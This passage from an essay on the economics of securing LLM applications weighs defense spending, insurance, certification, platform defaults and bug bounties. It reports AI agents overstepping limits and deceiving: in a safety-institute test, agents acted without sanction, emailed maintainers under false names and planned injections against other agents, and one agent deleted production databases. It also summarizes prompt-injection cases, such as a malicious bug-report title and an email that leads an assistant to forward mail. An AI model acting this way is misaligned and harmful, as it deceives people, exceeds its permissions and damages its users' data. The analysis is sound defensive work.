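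But another of Herley's reasons for ignoring advice doesn't excuse a builder. American banks usually reimburse victims of online theft, so customers have little to gain by preventing it, but the bank still loses the money. A builder can defend leaving out an approval step by showing that adding it would cost more than the total harm to the practice and its clients. Showing only that a breach would cost the builder itself very little doesn't justify its budget, because the harm to others is an externality.

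### The value of waiting

A firm may do better to wait before buying even a precaution that passes Herley's test. Gordon and Loeb made this argument with William Lucyshyn in 2003, and restated it with Lei Zhou in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They treat the chance to invest later as a "real option", an opportunity to spend money without being obliged to. The option is worth more when the benefits are uncertain and the firm can't recover what it has spent.

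In their example, a firm can pay a nonrefundable $1 million to hire security consultants for a year, or for the rest of the year if it waits. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which after one month.

- If the firm hires them now, it expects to prevent $1.44 million of losses over twelve months, for a net gain of $440,000.
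- If it waits a month, it hires them only if the losses turn out to be $200,000 a month. They then prevent $2.2 million over eleven months, for a net gain of $1.2 million. This happens half the time, so the expected gain is $600,000.

Waiting is therefore worth $160,000, although the firm has no extra protection for a month.

Defenses against prompt injection are similarly uncertain, and a builder that waits may get better ones from its model provider at no extra cost. Willison reports a test in July 2026 in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models running in an automatic safety mode of the company's coding tool. Anthropic commissioned the test, but an outside firm ran it using attack scenarios withheld from Anthropic. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a different kind of attack that he said worked 80% of the time against the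 same mode. A builder could reasonably wait to see how such methods develop before paying for its own filter. It has less reason to delay using a sandbox, which Rehberger recommended, because a sandbox limits the damage from any attack that succeeds.

Waiting is useful only if the builder learns something from it. The firm in the example discovers its true losses after a month, but the email assistant's builder could wait years without learning whether anyone has copied its customers' mail. Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told a congressional subcommittee that it is often best to defer certain security investments because their benefits are hard to estimate. He also pointed out that the better a firm's security is, the fewer losses it observes, but said that the difficulty of estimating these benefits does not excuse a firm from doing so.

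The option to wait also loses its value if the builder can easily reverse the investment. A guardrail sold by monthly subscription is easy to cancel, so the builder can learn by trying it. Redesigning the assistant to separate strangers' text from its tools is harder to undo, so there is more to gain from waiting.

The consultants' example counts only the firm's own losses. If the firm bears 30% of total losses, as in the Gordon–Loeb example, the consultants would prevent about $133,000 or $667,000 in total losses a month. Hiring them now would produce an expected net gain of $3.8 million for the firm and everyone else combined. If the firm waits and hires them only when its own savings are high, that combined gain is about $3.2 million. Waiting is therefore worth $160,000 to the firm but costs the whole group about $630,000.

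Better information can shorten the wait. In the 2015 version of the example, other firms share what they know about breaches, which lets the firm predict its savings with 85% accuracy. Its best strategy is then to hire the consultants immediately if predicted savings are high and wait if they are low, for an expected gain of $646,000. Acting on the prediction is better than waiting a month whenever its accuracy is above 72%.

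### Attacks outside the laboratory

Both arguments depend on how much harm attacks do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for prompt injections that people had placed on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for phrases common in such attacks, then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the archive, about one address in 124,000 contained an injection.

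Most of these injections were not attempts to steal anything. The table counts some of them more than once because an injection can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
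| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine targeted the system's own instructions and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 injections, included in the first row, were meant to make the system run a harmful command. The researchers also had 13 models summarize pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

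Google searched the same public archive and found that many apparent injections were research papers or articles about the subject. SecurityWeek reported that the rest included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google mostly found individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

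These results support builders who think the average web page poses little danger. They are less reassuring about the email assistant, because a thief who wants the practice's tax returns can email the assistant instead of waiting for it to visit a web page. Neither search covered private email, and both could have missed an attacker who avoided the usual phrases.

Reports of individual incidents cover more kinds of attack, but they often mix criminal attacks with researchers' demonstrations and agents' mistakes, so the table separates the three.

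| Incident | What caused it | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email connector that copied messages, 2025 | Attacker: malicious code | Private mail went to the publisher |
| Drift, 2025 | Attacker: stolen credentials | Theft of customer data, with more than 700 organizations potentially affected |
| Cline, a coding assistant, 2026 | Attacker: prompt injection and a weakness in the release process | Unwanted software in a published version |
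| Meta's support bot, 2026 | Attacker: a missing identity check | Stolen Instagram accounts |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Researchers: prompt injection | None reported |
| Copilot for Word, 2026 | Researcher: prompt injection that copies itself into new documents | None reported |
| Runaway agent, 2026 | The agent's own behavior | A $50,000 cloud bill |

The Cline case is the clearest example of real attackers using prompt injection. Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. As Willison recounts, the researcher Adnan Khan found that a malicious title on a report could make the agent run commands. The agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared stored files with a process that did. Khan reported the problem, Cline didn't act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of the product. The tampered version only installed OpenClaw, the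 personal assistant, but the attacker could have made it install something much worse.

The other three attacks exploited stolen credentials, malicious code or a missing check. These few well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that ordinary weaknesses have so far done more harm than prompt injection. A builder could cite this record to defend spending little on injection filters, but not to defend leaving out login checks.

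Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not that criminals use it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Customers may not have lost anything as a result. But Superhuman fixed its product after researchers reported the problem, so demonstrations may be one reason there are few victims.

Agents also cause damage without an attacker. Pogorelec (2026) describes one case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188. The latter is by Cyera, which sells data-security products, including one that supervises agents. These cases strengthen the argument for least privilege and spending limits, which help whether an agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. They are not evidence that a builder should buy a prompt-injection filter,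 which would not have prevented them.

IBM's breach study comes closer to measuring losses, but it covers only organizations that had a breach, so it can't show how often an average builder loses money.

### Why past losses may be a poor guide

Some losses never become public. Eight corporate security executives who met with Gordon and colleagues were reluctant to give details, even after a promise of anonymity. Other losses are hard to measure. Deep and colleagues cite a 2026 leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. A token is like a password for a program, so the harm depends on how many people used the stolen tokens before the owners replaced them.

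Underreporting means the true total is higher than the known one, but it may still be too low to justify a particular defense. Even if the practice's expected loss were five times the $2,000 assumed above, the approval step would cost almost three times as much as it could save.

Losses may also be rare but very large. If a builder has a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost everyone affected a total of $10 million, it is worth spending up to $100,000 a year to eliminate the risk. Yet about nine out of ten such builders would go a decade without a breach. Herley's use of averages is still correct, but the average has to include disasters that most builders have never experienced.

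A clean record is even less informative when products share a model and can fail together. If 1,000 products each have an independent 1% chance of a breach every year, about 40 breaches should happen in four years. If none do, the risk is almost certainly lower than 1%. But if all 1,000 depend on the same model and would fail together once a century on average, there is a 96% chance that nothing happens in four years, so their clean record is no more informative than that of a single product.

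Shared software can also connect products in this way. Five of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities that He and colleagues studied were in software development kits, which are ready-made code for building connectors and the programs that use them. A flaw in such a kit can spread to every product built with it. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to call language models. Willison noted that the coding tool's automatic safety mode would not have protected users from that kind of attack, because by default it let the tool install components that a project already listed.

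The danger may also be growing. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although two scans are too few to establish a trend and the starting number was small. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents with hidden instructions.

Better AI could mean that attacking a small target like the practice takes less effort. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models with their makers' cyber safety filters turned off. According to Willison, the institute found 19 instances, across 122 attempts, of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent mistook an outside software project for part of its task, emailed the project's maintainers under false names, and planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. The attacks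 failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. But a criminal with similar tools could write a different email to every accountancy practice in the country, when previously only a large target might have justified the effort.

Better models are also harder to trick, so it isn't clear that losses per assistant will rise. But a builder can't assume that an assistant that also pays bills will have the same loss rate as one that only summarized mail.

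### When a shortcut keeps working

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization gradually accepts the breaking of a safety rule. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely, so the damage came to seem acceptable.

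Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison quotes. When companies let a model take important actions without supervision, usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax further. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The email assistant's builder could make this mistake in small steps that each look reasonable. At first, an employee approves every message. After six months without a known breach, the builder lets the assistant reply to existing clients on its own. Six months later, it drops approval for messages to new addresses, and six months after that, for attachments. The builder now has eighteen months without a known breach, but during that time the assistant could not send files to strangers without approval. The early months may also have been quiet because few attackers knew the product existed.

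Dismissing every year without an incident as evidence would be equally wrong, because then no experience could justify dropping a useless precaution. Herley's remedy for unfalsifiable advice is to state in advance what would count as evidence, and it works here too. Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a coding-agent security disaster comparable to Challenger, and in August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. A builder could set a similar test by attacking its own assistant before removing each approval step, and keeping the step if too many attacks succeed.

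### Cheap defenses, unproven defenses and unsafe features

Whether low spending is sensible depends mostly on what the builder has declined to do.

The case that builders underinvest is strongest when they leave out a cheap protection that works. A $500 login check pays for itself within a year if it removes a 0.25% chance of a $200,000 loss. Waiting has little value, because the builder already knows what a login does and what it costs. Criminals already exploit such gaps, as the Instagram thefts show. Herley's argument can justify leaving a login off a test server that holds no real data and can't run dangerous commands, but not off a server that exposes a customer database.

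Low spending is easiest to defend when a builder declines an expensive defense that may not work. A guardrail can be expensive even if the software is free. If the practice receives 1,000 harmless emails a day and the guardrail flags 1% of them, staff have ten false alarms to deal with each day. At five minutes each, these cost about $8,300 a year. If the guardrail stops 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it is worth using only if successful attacks would cost everyone more than about $21,000 a year without it. Nobody knows whether they would, so two careful builders could reach different decisions. A builder who declines the guardrail should still limit what a successful attack can do, since that is often cheaper and doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

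A builder may also ship a feature that no available defense makes safe, such as an assistant that reads strangers' mail, has access to the whole archive, and sends files without approval. The builder's security budget is then a poor measure of its care. It may have bought every filter on the market, or sensibly bought none because none would help enough. The remaining defense is to leave the feature out, which means giving up whatever it would have been worth.

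For example, suppose automatic sending is worth $1,200 a year to the practice, which pays the builder that much extra for it. If the feature causes expected losses of $3,000 a year and the builder bears 30% of them, the builder gains $300 a year by offering it, while everyone together loses $1,800. Offering it is underinvestment, because the builder could prevent $3,000 of harm by giving up $1,200. If the feature were worth $5,000 to the practice, offering it would be the right decision even though nobody could make it safe, but the practice's clients would still bear losses they never agreed to.

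## Can insurers, certifiers, large customers and platforms reward better security?

A builder that earns an extra $300 a year from an unsafe feature will probably keep offering it unless someone makes it less profitable. An insurer could charge the builder more, a certifier could refuse to certify it, and a large customer could buy from a rival. The platform that hosts the product could also leave the feature off until the builder turned it on. Each would need a way to tell careful builders from careless ones and a reason to make the effort.

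### How a premium could reward care

An insurer takes over an uncertain loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. Suppose courts make the builder in the Gordon–Loeb example pay the full $1 million cost of any breach, and the builder can insure against that cost. Its security spending then depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

| Insurance | Security spending | Probability of a breach |
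| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $123,600 | 22% |
| Pays the whole loss, same premium for every builder | $0 | 50% |
| Pays 60% of the loss, same premium for every builder | $41,400 | 35% |
| Pays the whole loss, premium falls by half of any drop in expected losses | $58,100 | 32% |
| Pays the whole loss, premium falls by the full drop | $123,600 | 22% |

A builder with full insurance at a uniform premium gains nothing from security, so it spends nothing on it. Insurers limit this moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder and by charging careful policyholders less. If better security cut the premium by as much as it cut expected losses, the builder would spend as much on security as it would without insurance, but a breach could no longer ruin it.

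Insurers could in principle reward better security. They see breaches at many firms, so they may know which defenses prevent losses when a single builder doesn't. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's loss prevention, which can include inspections, safety research and refusing to insure careless firms, outweighs the moral hazard.

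Insurance alone doesn't correct an externality, because an insurer charges only for losses it might have to pay. If the law left 70% of the loss with the accountancy practice and its clients, even a perfectly accurate premium would lead the builder to spend only $22,500 on security.

### Scarce data and shared failures

To calculate such a premium, an insurer must know how likely a breach is and how much each defense helps. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have little claims data on losses caused by AI, which makes the risk hard to price. The data also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from products that did much less.

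They suggest that insurers test products directly instead of waiting for claims, and they cite nuclear power as a precedent. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which a later study found roughly right. A government report from the same period put the figure at one in 20,000 years. The insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, but they employed engineers and inspected the plants.

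An insurer can afford to inspect a power station thoroughly, but this is harder with a ten-person firm. If the firm pays $10,000 a year for its policy, a $20,000 penetration test would cost the insurer two years of premiums. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes the cheaper method of estimating losses from records of what an agent does and what it has access to.

Even with good data, insurers would struggle with losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 builders, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million breach. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the breaches are independent, claims will exceed $18 million less than once a century. If all the builders share a model and fail together once a century, the insurer needs $1 billion to pay the claims. Investors might want 5% a year for supplying the money beyond expected claims. That would raise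 the premium from about $10,400 per builder to about $59,500, and a builder's own login checks would not reduce the extra $49,100.

Real insurers are in a similar position. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers hold more than 80% of the business market for model access. Insurers have responded by setting low coverage limits and refusing to cover failures at the model provider. Trout and colleagues support these exclusions for now, but warn that without detailed logs an insurer often can't tell a model failure from a builder's mistake. A successful prompt injection usually involves both, as when a model follows instructions in a stranger's email and the builder has allowed it to send files.

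### AI exclusions in 2026

Most business insurance was written before insurers considered AI agents, and it covered many AI losses only because it did not exclude them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some breaches of privacy. It defines generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which includes the email assistant.

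The exclusions spread quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted no such filings with state regulators in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence on AI risk, notes in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that these filings cover forms insurers may use, and many customers' policies may not contain them yet.

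The standard exclusions probably matter less for security than their number suggests, because general liability insurance mainly pays for injured people and damaged property, while a breach of the email assistant would mostly cause financial losses. Some insurers have written broader exclusions, such as a clause quoted in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the insured firm's use of generative AI. In a policy for professional mistakes, that clause could leave the builder with no cover for its main product.

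Cyber insurance is more relevant, and here insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. Claims Journal reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are all reviewing or adapting their policies. QBE says it still pays if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. The difficulty is that most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorized access. When the assistant forwards the practice's mail because a stranger's email told it to, it uses access that the practice gave it on purpose. Cases with no attacker are harder still. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted production databases at a company called PocketOS, according to Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

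Even insurers are reluctant to say which policy covers which AI losses. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM with four examples of such losses: a payment fraud using faked voices or video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at a model provider. The two firms say that each example involves different policies, but they don't say which.

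A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Policies from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as poor performance, invented facts and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and describe the policies as expensive and often narrow. Much of this cover is for an AI system's own mistakes, so a builder worried about attackers would have to check whether a policy covers attacks.

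### Does an exclusion make a builder more careful?

An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the builder, which can encourage care. The effect depends on how much the builder owns, since it can't lose more than that, and on the insurance it had before. The table shows how much builders of different sizes would spend on security if courts made them pay for a $1 million breach.

| Builder's assets | Insured, same premium for all | Insured, premium follows risk | Excluded |
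| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $0 | $123,600 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $0 | $123,600 | $58,100 |
| $1 million or more | $0 | $123,600 | $123,600 |

In this example, an exclusion weakens the builder's incentive to be careful only if the insurance it removes had rewarded care. Silent AI cover did not, because insurers didn't ask about AI when they set premiums. The exclusions of 2026 therefore probably gave wealthier builders more reason to be careful and made little difference to the smallest. They can still hurt victims, because a builder with $200,000 and no insurance can pay the practice and its clients at most $200,000 of their $1 million loss.

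Builders also can't react to an exclusion they don't know about. Kenneally says many companies have lost protection without realizing it, often without being notified.

Insurance could do the most good for the builder with $200,000, since it is the only arrangement in the table that gets that builder to spend anything. But the builder would never choose to buy it, because going without costs an expected $100,000 a year, while the premium and the security work would cost $347,200. Someone else, such as the accountancy practice or lawmakers, would have to require it. Trout favors a legal requirement only for the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and only for catastrophic risks. He thinks insurance is less likely to improve safety where losses are small and fall on a product's own customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would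 gain from more demand for AI insurance but did not fund the research.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is mixed. For *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine Lloyd's of London underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, and reviewed earlier studies. In one of those studies, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators did not account for the applicant's security.

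Discounts for good security were usually small compared with its cost. Woods and Moore also point out that a discount for defenses a firm already has doesn't encourage it to buy new ones. Contracts rarely required customers to maintain particular defenses. Brokers, who earn a percentage of the premium, sent applicants to the insurers that asked the fewest questions, so an insurer that investigated thoroughly risked losing business.

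Insurers were more useful after a breach, when they supplied lawyers and investigators. It makes sense for them to focus there, because they can see a fast response reduce the claim they are about to pay, but they can't see the breach that a login check prevented. A theoretical model by Hui, Hui and Yue, in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, has a similar result. In most cases in the model, insurance leads a firm to do less to prevent breaches and more to limit the damage afterward.

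In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say that most cyber insurers still set premiums by revenue and industry, and expect AI insurers to do the same. They think insurers lack the expertise to assess AI systems, and that competition for a growing market will discourage them from paying for that expertise.

Insurers may still have improved one important security practice. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, meaning logins that require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Trout and colleagues also count it among the minimum controls that insurers came to agree on, but think insurers could have spread it much earlier if they had agreed before ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021. Software companies and regulators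 were promoting it too, so it is unclear how much credit insurers deserve.

These accounts are compatible. Insurers have been bad at rewarding small improvements with small discounts, but after heavy losses they could refuse firms that lacked one specific, well-understood defense. For LLM applications, they could similarly refuse any builder that leaves a connector to customer data without a login, which an insurer can check from outside in seconds. Trout and colleagues mention another simple test, the "rule of two", which resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but allows an agent at most two of the three elements and treats the ability to make important changes as equivalent to the ability to send data out. The email assistant would fail this test unless a person approved its messages.

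An insurer also has limited reason to press hard for better security. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance pays for only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach, so an insurer saves about 28 cents for each dollar of loss it helps prevent. Where one customer's breach can spread to other firms, as in Kunreuther and Heal's examples, an insurer that covers many of those firms could save more. None of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned this possibility.

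### Trust seals and who applies for them

A certificate could solve the lemons problem by helping customers identify careful builders without testing the products themselves. But it can also make the problem worse. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) used independent safety ratings to compare websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. It found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

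Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, meaning that less trustworthy sites were more likely to seek the seal, not that the seal made sites worse. Suppose a seal for email assistants costs $5,000 a year and the certifier checks very little. A well-known builder would gain only $2,000 from it because customers already trust the firm, while an unknown and careless builder would gain $10,000. Only the careless builder would buy the seal, so customers would do better to avoid assistants that carry it.

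A strict test changes who applies. If the careless builder had to spend $20,000 fixing its product before it could pass, the seal would no longer be worth $10,000 to it. Once customers noticed that only careful builders passed, well-known firms might find the seal worth having. Edelman found no such adverse selection for a Better Business Bureau seal that had stricter requirements.

Certifiers have a reason to be lenient, because the applicant usually pays them and can go elsewhere. In 2014, TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that, between 2006 and 2013, it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

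### Certificates for AI products

Builders can now choose between several AI certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the main international standards bodies, and AIUC-1 comes from AIUC.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First released | 2023 | 2025 |
| What it covers | How an organization manages its AI systems | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents used by businesses |
| Must the product reach a set score in tests? | No | Yes |
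| How often the certifier checks | Usually yearly audits, with a full audit every three years | Tests every quarter |
| How often the standard changes | Every few years | Every quarter |
| Who pays for certification | The organization that wants the certificate | The company that wants the certificate |

Much of this comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, as they disclose. They also list disadvantages of AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, which is more burdensome than ISO/IEC 42001, changes more often, and doesn't cover the model provider's controls.

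ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to define and document how it checks its AI systems, but does not specify what results those checks must produce. A builder could meet this requirement, record the risk of prompt injection, decide to accept it, and sell an assistant that an attacker could trick into forwarding a user's email. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the product is secure.

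AIUC-1 comes closer to what the accountancy practice wants to know. Its quarterly tests also make sense because model updates can change a product's behavior overnight. But any standard test gives builders a reason to prepare for that particular test. PIGuard's uneven results show that a passing score may be a poor guide to how a product handles attacks outside the test.

Unlike TRUSTe, AIUC also works in AI insurance, which could discourage lenient testing because it could lead to claims. How strong this incentive is depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself rather than leaving to the insurers behind it. There seems to be no study yet of whether products with either certificate suffer fewer breaches.

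An older British scheme has more evidence behind it. Cyber Essentials, which the government launched in 2014, covers five basic defenses, including access control and timely software updates. The government reports that organizations with these defenses make 92% fewer insurance claims. Selection probably explains some of that gap, in the opposite direction from Edelman's, since firms that apply may have been careful already. But the scheme concentrates on ordinary weaknesses with known fixes, which are the easiest for certifiers to check. A comparable certificate for LLM applications could cover logins, permissions and outgoing connections, and leave out any claim that the model resists manipulation.

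### What large customers can demand

Britain requires Cyber Essentials certification for some government contracts, which gives suppliers a direct reason to get certified. A large customer has more to gain from checking a builder's security than a small one, such as an accountancy practice, and more power to demand changes. If the builder sells the same product to everybody, smaller customers benefit from those changes too.

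A large customer can get a vendor to improve security for other customers too, as the US government did with Microsoft in 2023. Hackers had broken into email accounts at several US government agencies, and the State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive service with detailed logs, which many other customers lacked. Microsoft agreed to provide more of these logs at no extra charge, but only after a serious breach and pressure from a customer the size of the US government.

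More often, a large customer sends a security questionnaire. Correct answers can still mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. The problem is worse for LLM applications, because a builder with any guardrail can truthfully answer that it has protection against prompt injection, even if the guardrail catches almost nothing. Trout and colleagues add that firms often answer such forms incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and that an annual form is out of date long before the next one.

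Customers would do better to ask what the product can do. For example, a customer could ask whether the assistant can send a file to a new address without approval, then try it. It could also put the answer in the contract, along with a right to test the product and a requirement that the builder carry insurance. The insurance requirement would give a builder with few assets more reason to prevent breaches, provided that its premium rose with its risk.

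Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard show that private firms can enforce security demands. They set detailed rules for shops that accept their cards, and they can fine a shop or cut it off. However, Woods and Moore point out that after nearly every major theft of card data, investigators decided that the shop had broken the rules. A shop that expects this verdict whatever it does has less reason to pay for compliance.

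Public buyers have been inconsistent. From 2022, the US government required its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 it withdrew the general requirement and left the decision to each agency. Private buyers can also ask for more than they enforce. In an open letter in April 2025, JPMorgan's head of security urged software suppliers to put security ahead of new features, but that doesn't show that any of them did. The interviews at IBM offer a little evidence that clients' concerns can change a developer's priorities.

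When large customers demand better security, smaller ones don't always benefit. A builder can offer better logs and stricter access controls only in an expensive plan, which leaves a small accountancy practice without the protections a bank gets. Customers also bargain mainly over their own losses, so they will demand protection for their clients only if they expect to lose money or business when those clients are harmed.

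### Safe defaults on platforms

A platform can turn on security features by default, which protects builders who never ask for them. Suppose 1,000 builders use the same framework (ready-made code for building agents), and the framework can block connections to unapproved internet addresses. If the block is off by default and 30% of builders turn it on, 300 builders have it. If it is on by default and 10% turn it off, 900 have it, even though builders have the same choice in both cases.

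There is good evidence from outside AI that defaults matter. Starting in 2021, Google turned on two-step login for more than 150 million users who had not asked for it, and later reported that takeovers of those accounts had fallen by half.

Many builders lack the knowledge to protect an agent, a problem that defaults address and better incentives alone don't. Eykholt and colleagues argue that the possible attacks on agents have outgrown the expertise of typical developers, so telling them to build securely is not enough. They want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple command.

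One of the two products they tested, a platform for designing agents, shows what happens without this. It had few restrictions because its developers saw it as a place to experiment. They assumed that customers would add safeguards before using their agents for real work. But customers could publish agents directly from the platform, so nothing forced them to add safeguards first. Customers might also have assumed that a large company's platform was already safe.

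A platform has mixed incentives to enforce security. It earns money when builders use it, but strict default security settings cause failed tasks, complaints and requests for help, and builders may move to a rival where their product works on the first try. This conflict arose with both Windows and MCP. A model provider also has too little reason to pay for protection that benefits every builder. But an attack on one builder's product can damage the platform's reputation with other builders' customers, a harm that a small builder has no reason to consider.

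A popular default, like a shared model, is a shared point of failure. A sandbox that 900 products rely on is still better than none, but the platform should spend far more on testing it than any single builder would.

### Checks in connector directories

The directories where builders find connectors and add-ons can check what they list. In early 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's directory and found that 341 were malicious, nearly all from one campaign. Within days, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to examine new add-ons, so cost can't explain why the directory had no such check at the start.

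The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, does less. It verifies that a publisher controls the name it lists a connector under, but leaves scanning for security problems to others. The name check stops an impostor from using another company's name, but it would not have stopped the publisher of the malicious email connector. That connector became malicious only in an update, so a directory would have had to examine every new version to catch it.

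A directory could also test every server it lists for missing logins and hide those that expose their tools to strangers. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on thousands of servers with automated requests, and a directory could use the same ones. It would have to make exceptions for public demonstrations. The main obstacle is probably commercial, because a directory attracts users partly by being large, and strict checks make it smaller. A builder could also avoid the test by running an unlisted server, though fewer people would find it.

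### Bug bounties and prompt-injection reports

A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, provides some of the missing information about how secure a product is. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that the bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers each cost about as much as employing one security specialist and accounted for roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities the developers fixed.

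Prompt injection fits this arrangement less easily. A programmer can fix an ordinary flaw once, but a model that ignores one hidden instruction may obey the same instruction when it is reworded. A builder that paid for every new wording could keep paying indefinitely, so companies have tended to pay for harmful results instead. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, offers up to $20,000 before bonuses for attacks such as making an assistant send the attacker a summary of someone's email. It doesn't pay for getting a model to produce content that it shouldn't.

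This is a sensible rule, but companies disagree about where the line falls:

- In 2025 the security company FireTail showed that invisible characters in an email or calendar invitation could mislead Google's Gemini. Google declined to treat this as a security bug because it depended on deceiving the user.
- Microsoft fixed a flaw that let injected instructions extract data from one of its Copilot assistants, but paid the researcher nothing because that assistant was outside its bounty program.
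- Anthropic closed a report from Johann Rehberger about injected instructions that could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account. It first classified the problem as a matter of model safety, then said that this had been a mistake and that such reports qualified.

A researcher who can't predict whether a company will accept a report of a security flaw has less reason to look for one. The company could remove much of this doubt by paying researchers who pass a specific test, such as getting its email assistant to forward a planted message.

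A bounty also takes staff time, because somebody has to read the reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written by AI. A ten-person firm might do better to invite a few trusted researchers to look for flaws than to offer a bounty to everyone.

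## Would security rules and disclosure duties change what builders do?

Insurance, certificates and bug bounties are mostly voluntary, so a careless builder can skip all of them. A law can apply to every builder, but lawmakers have to decide what to require of products that change several times a year.

### Four policy options

Moore's *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) sets out four kinds of policy, each aimed at a failure in the market for security.

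| Policy | Failure it addresses | When it works badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules set in advance | Firms ignore losses that fall on others | The regulator knows little about the harm or what minimum to require |
| Liability after harm | Firms ignore losses that fall on others | Victims rarely win, or the firm can't pay |
| Disclosure duties | Buyers and other firms can't see how often security fails | The people who learn of the problem can't influence the firm |
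| Duties on intermediaries | The wrongdoer is out of reach or can't pay | The intermediary can't detect or prevent the harm |

For the email assistant, an intermediary could be the model provider or a directory that lists connectors. Attackers are often anonymous or abroad, so requiring intermediaries to cut off dangerous products might achieve more than threatening to punish attackers.

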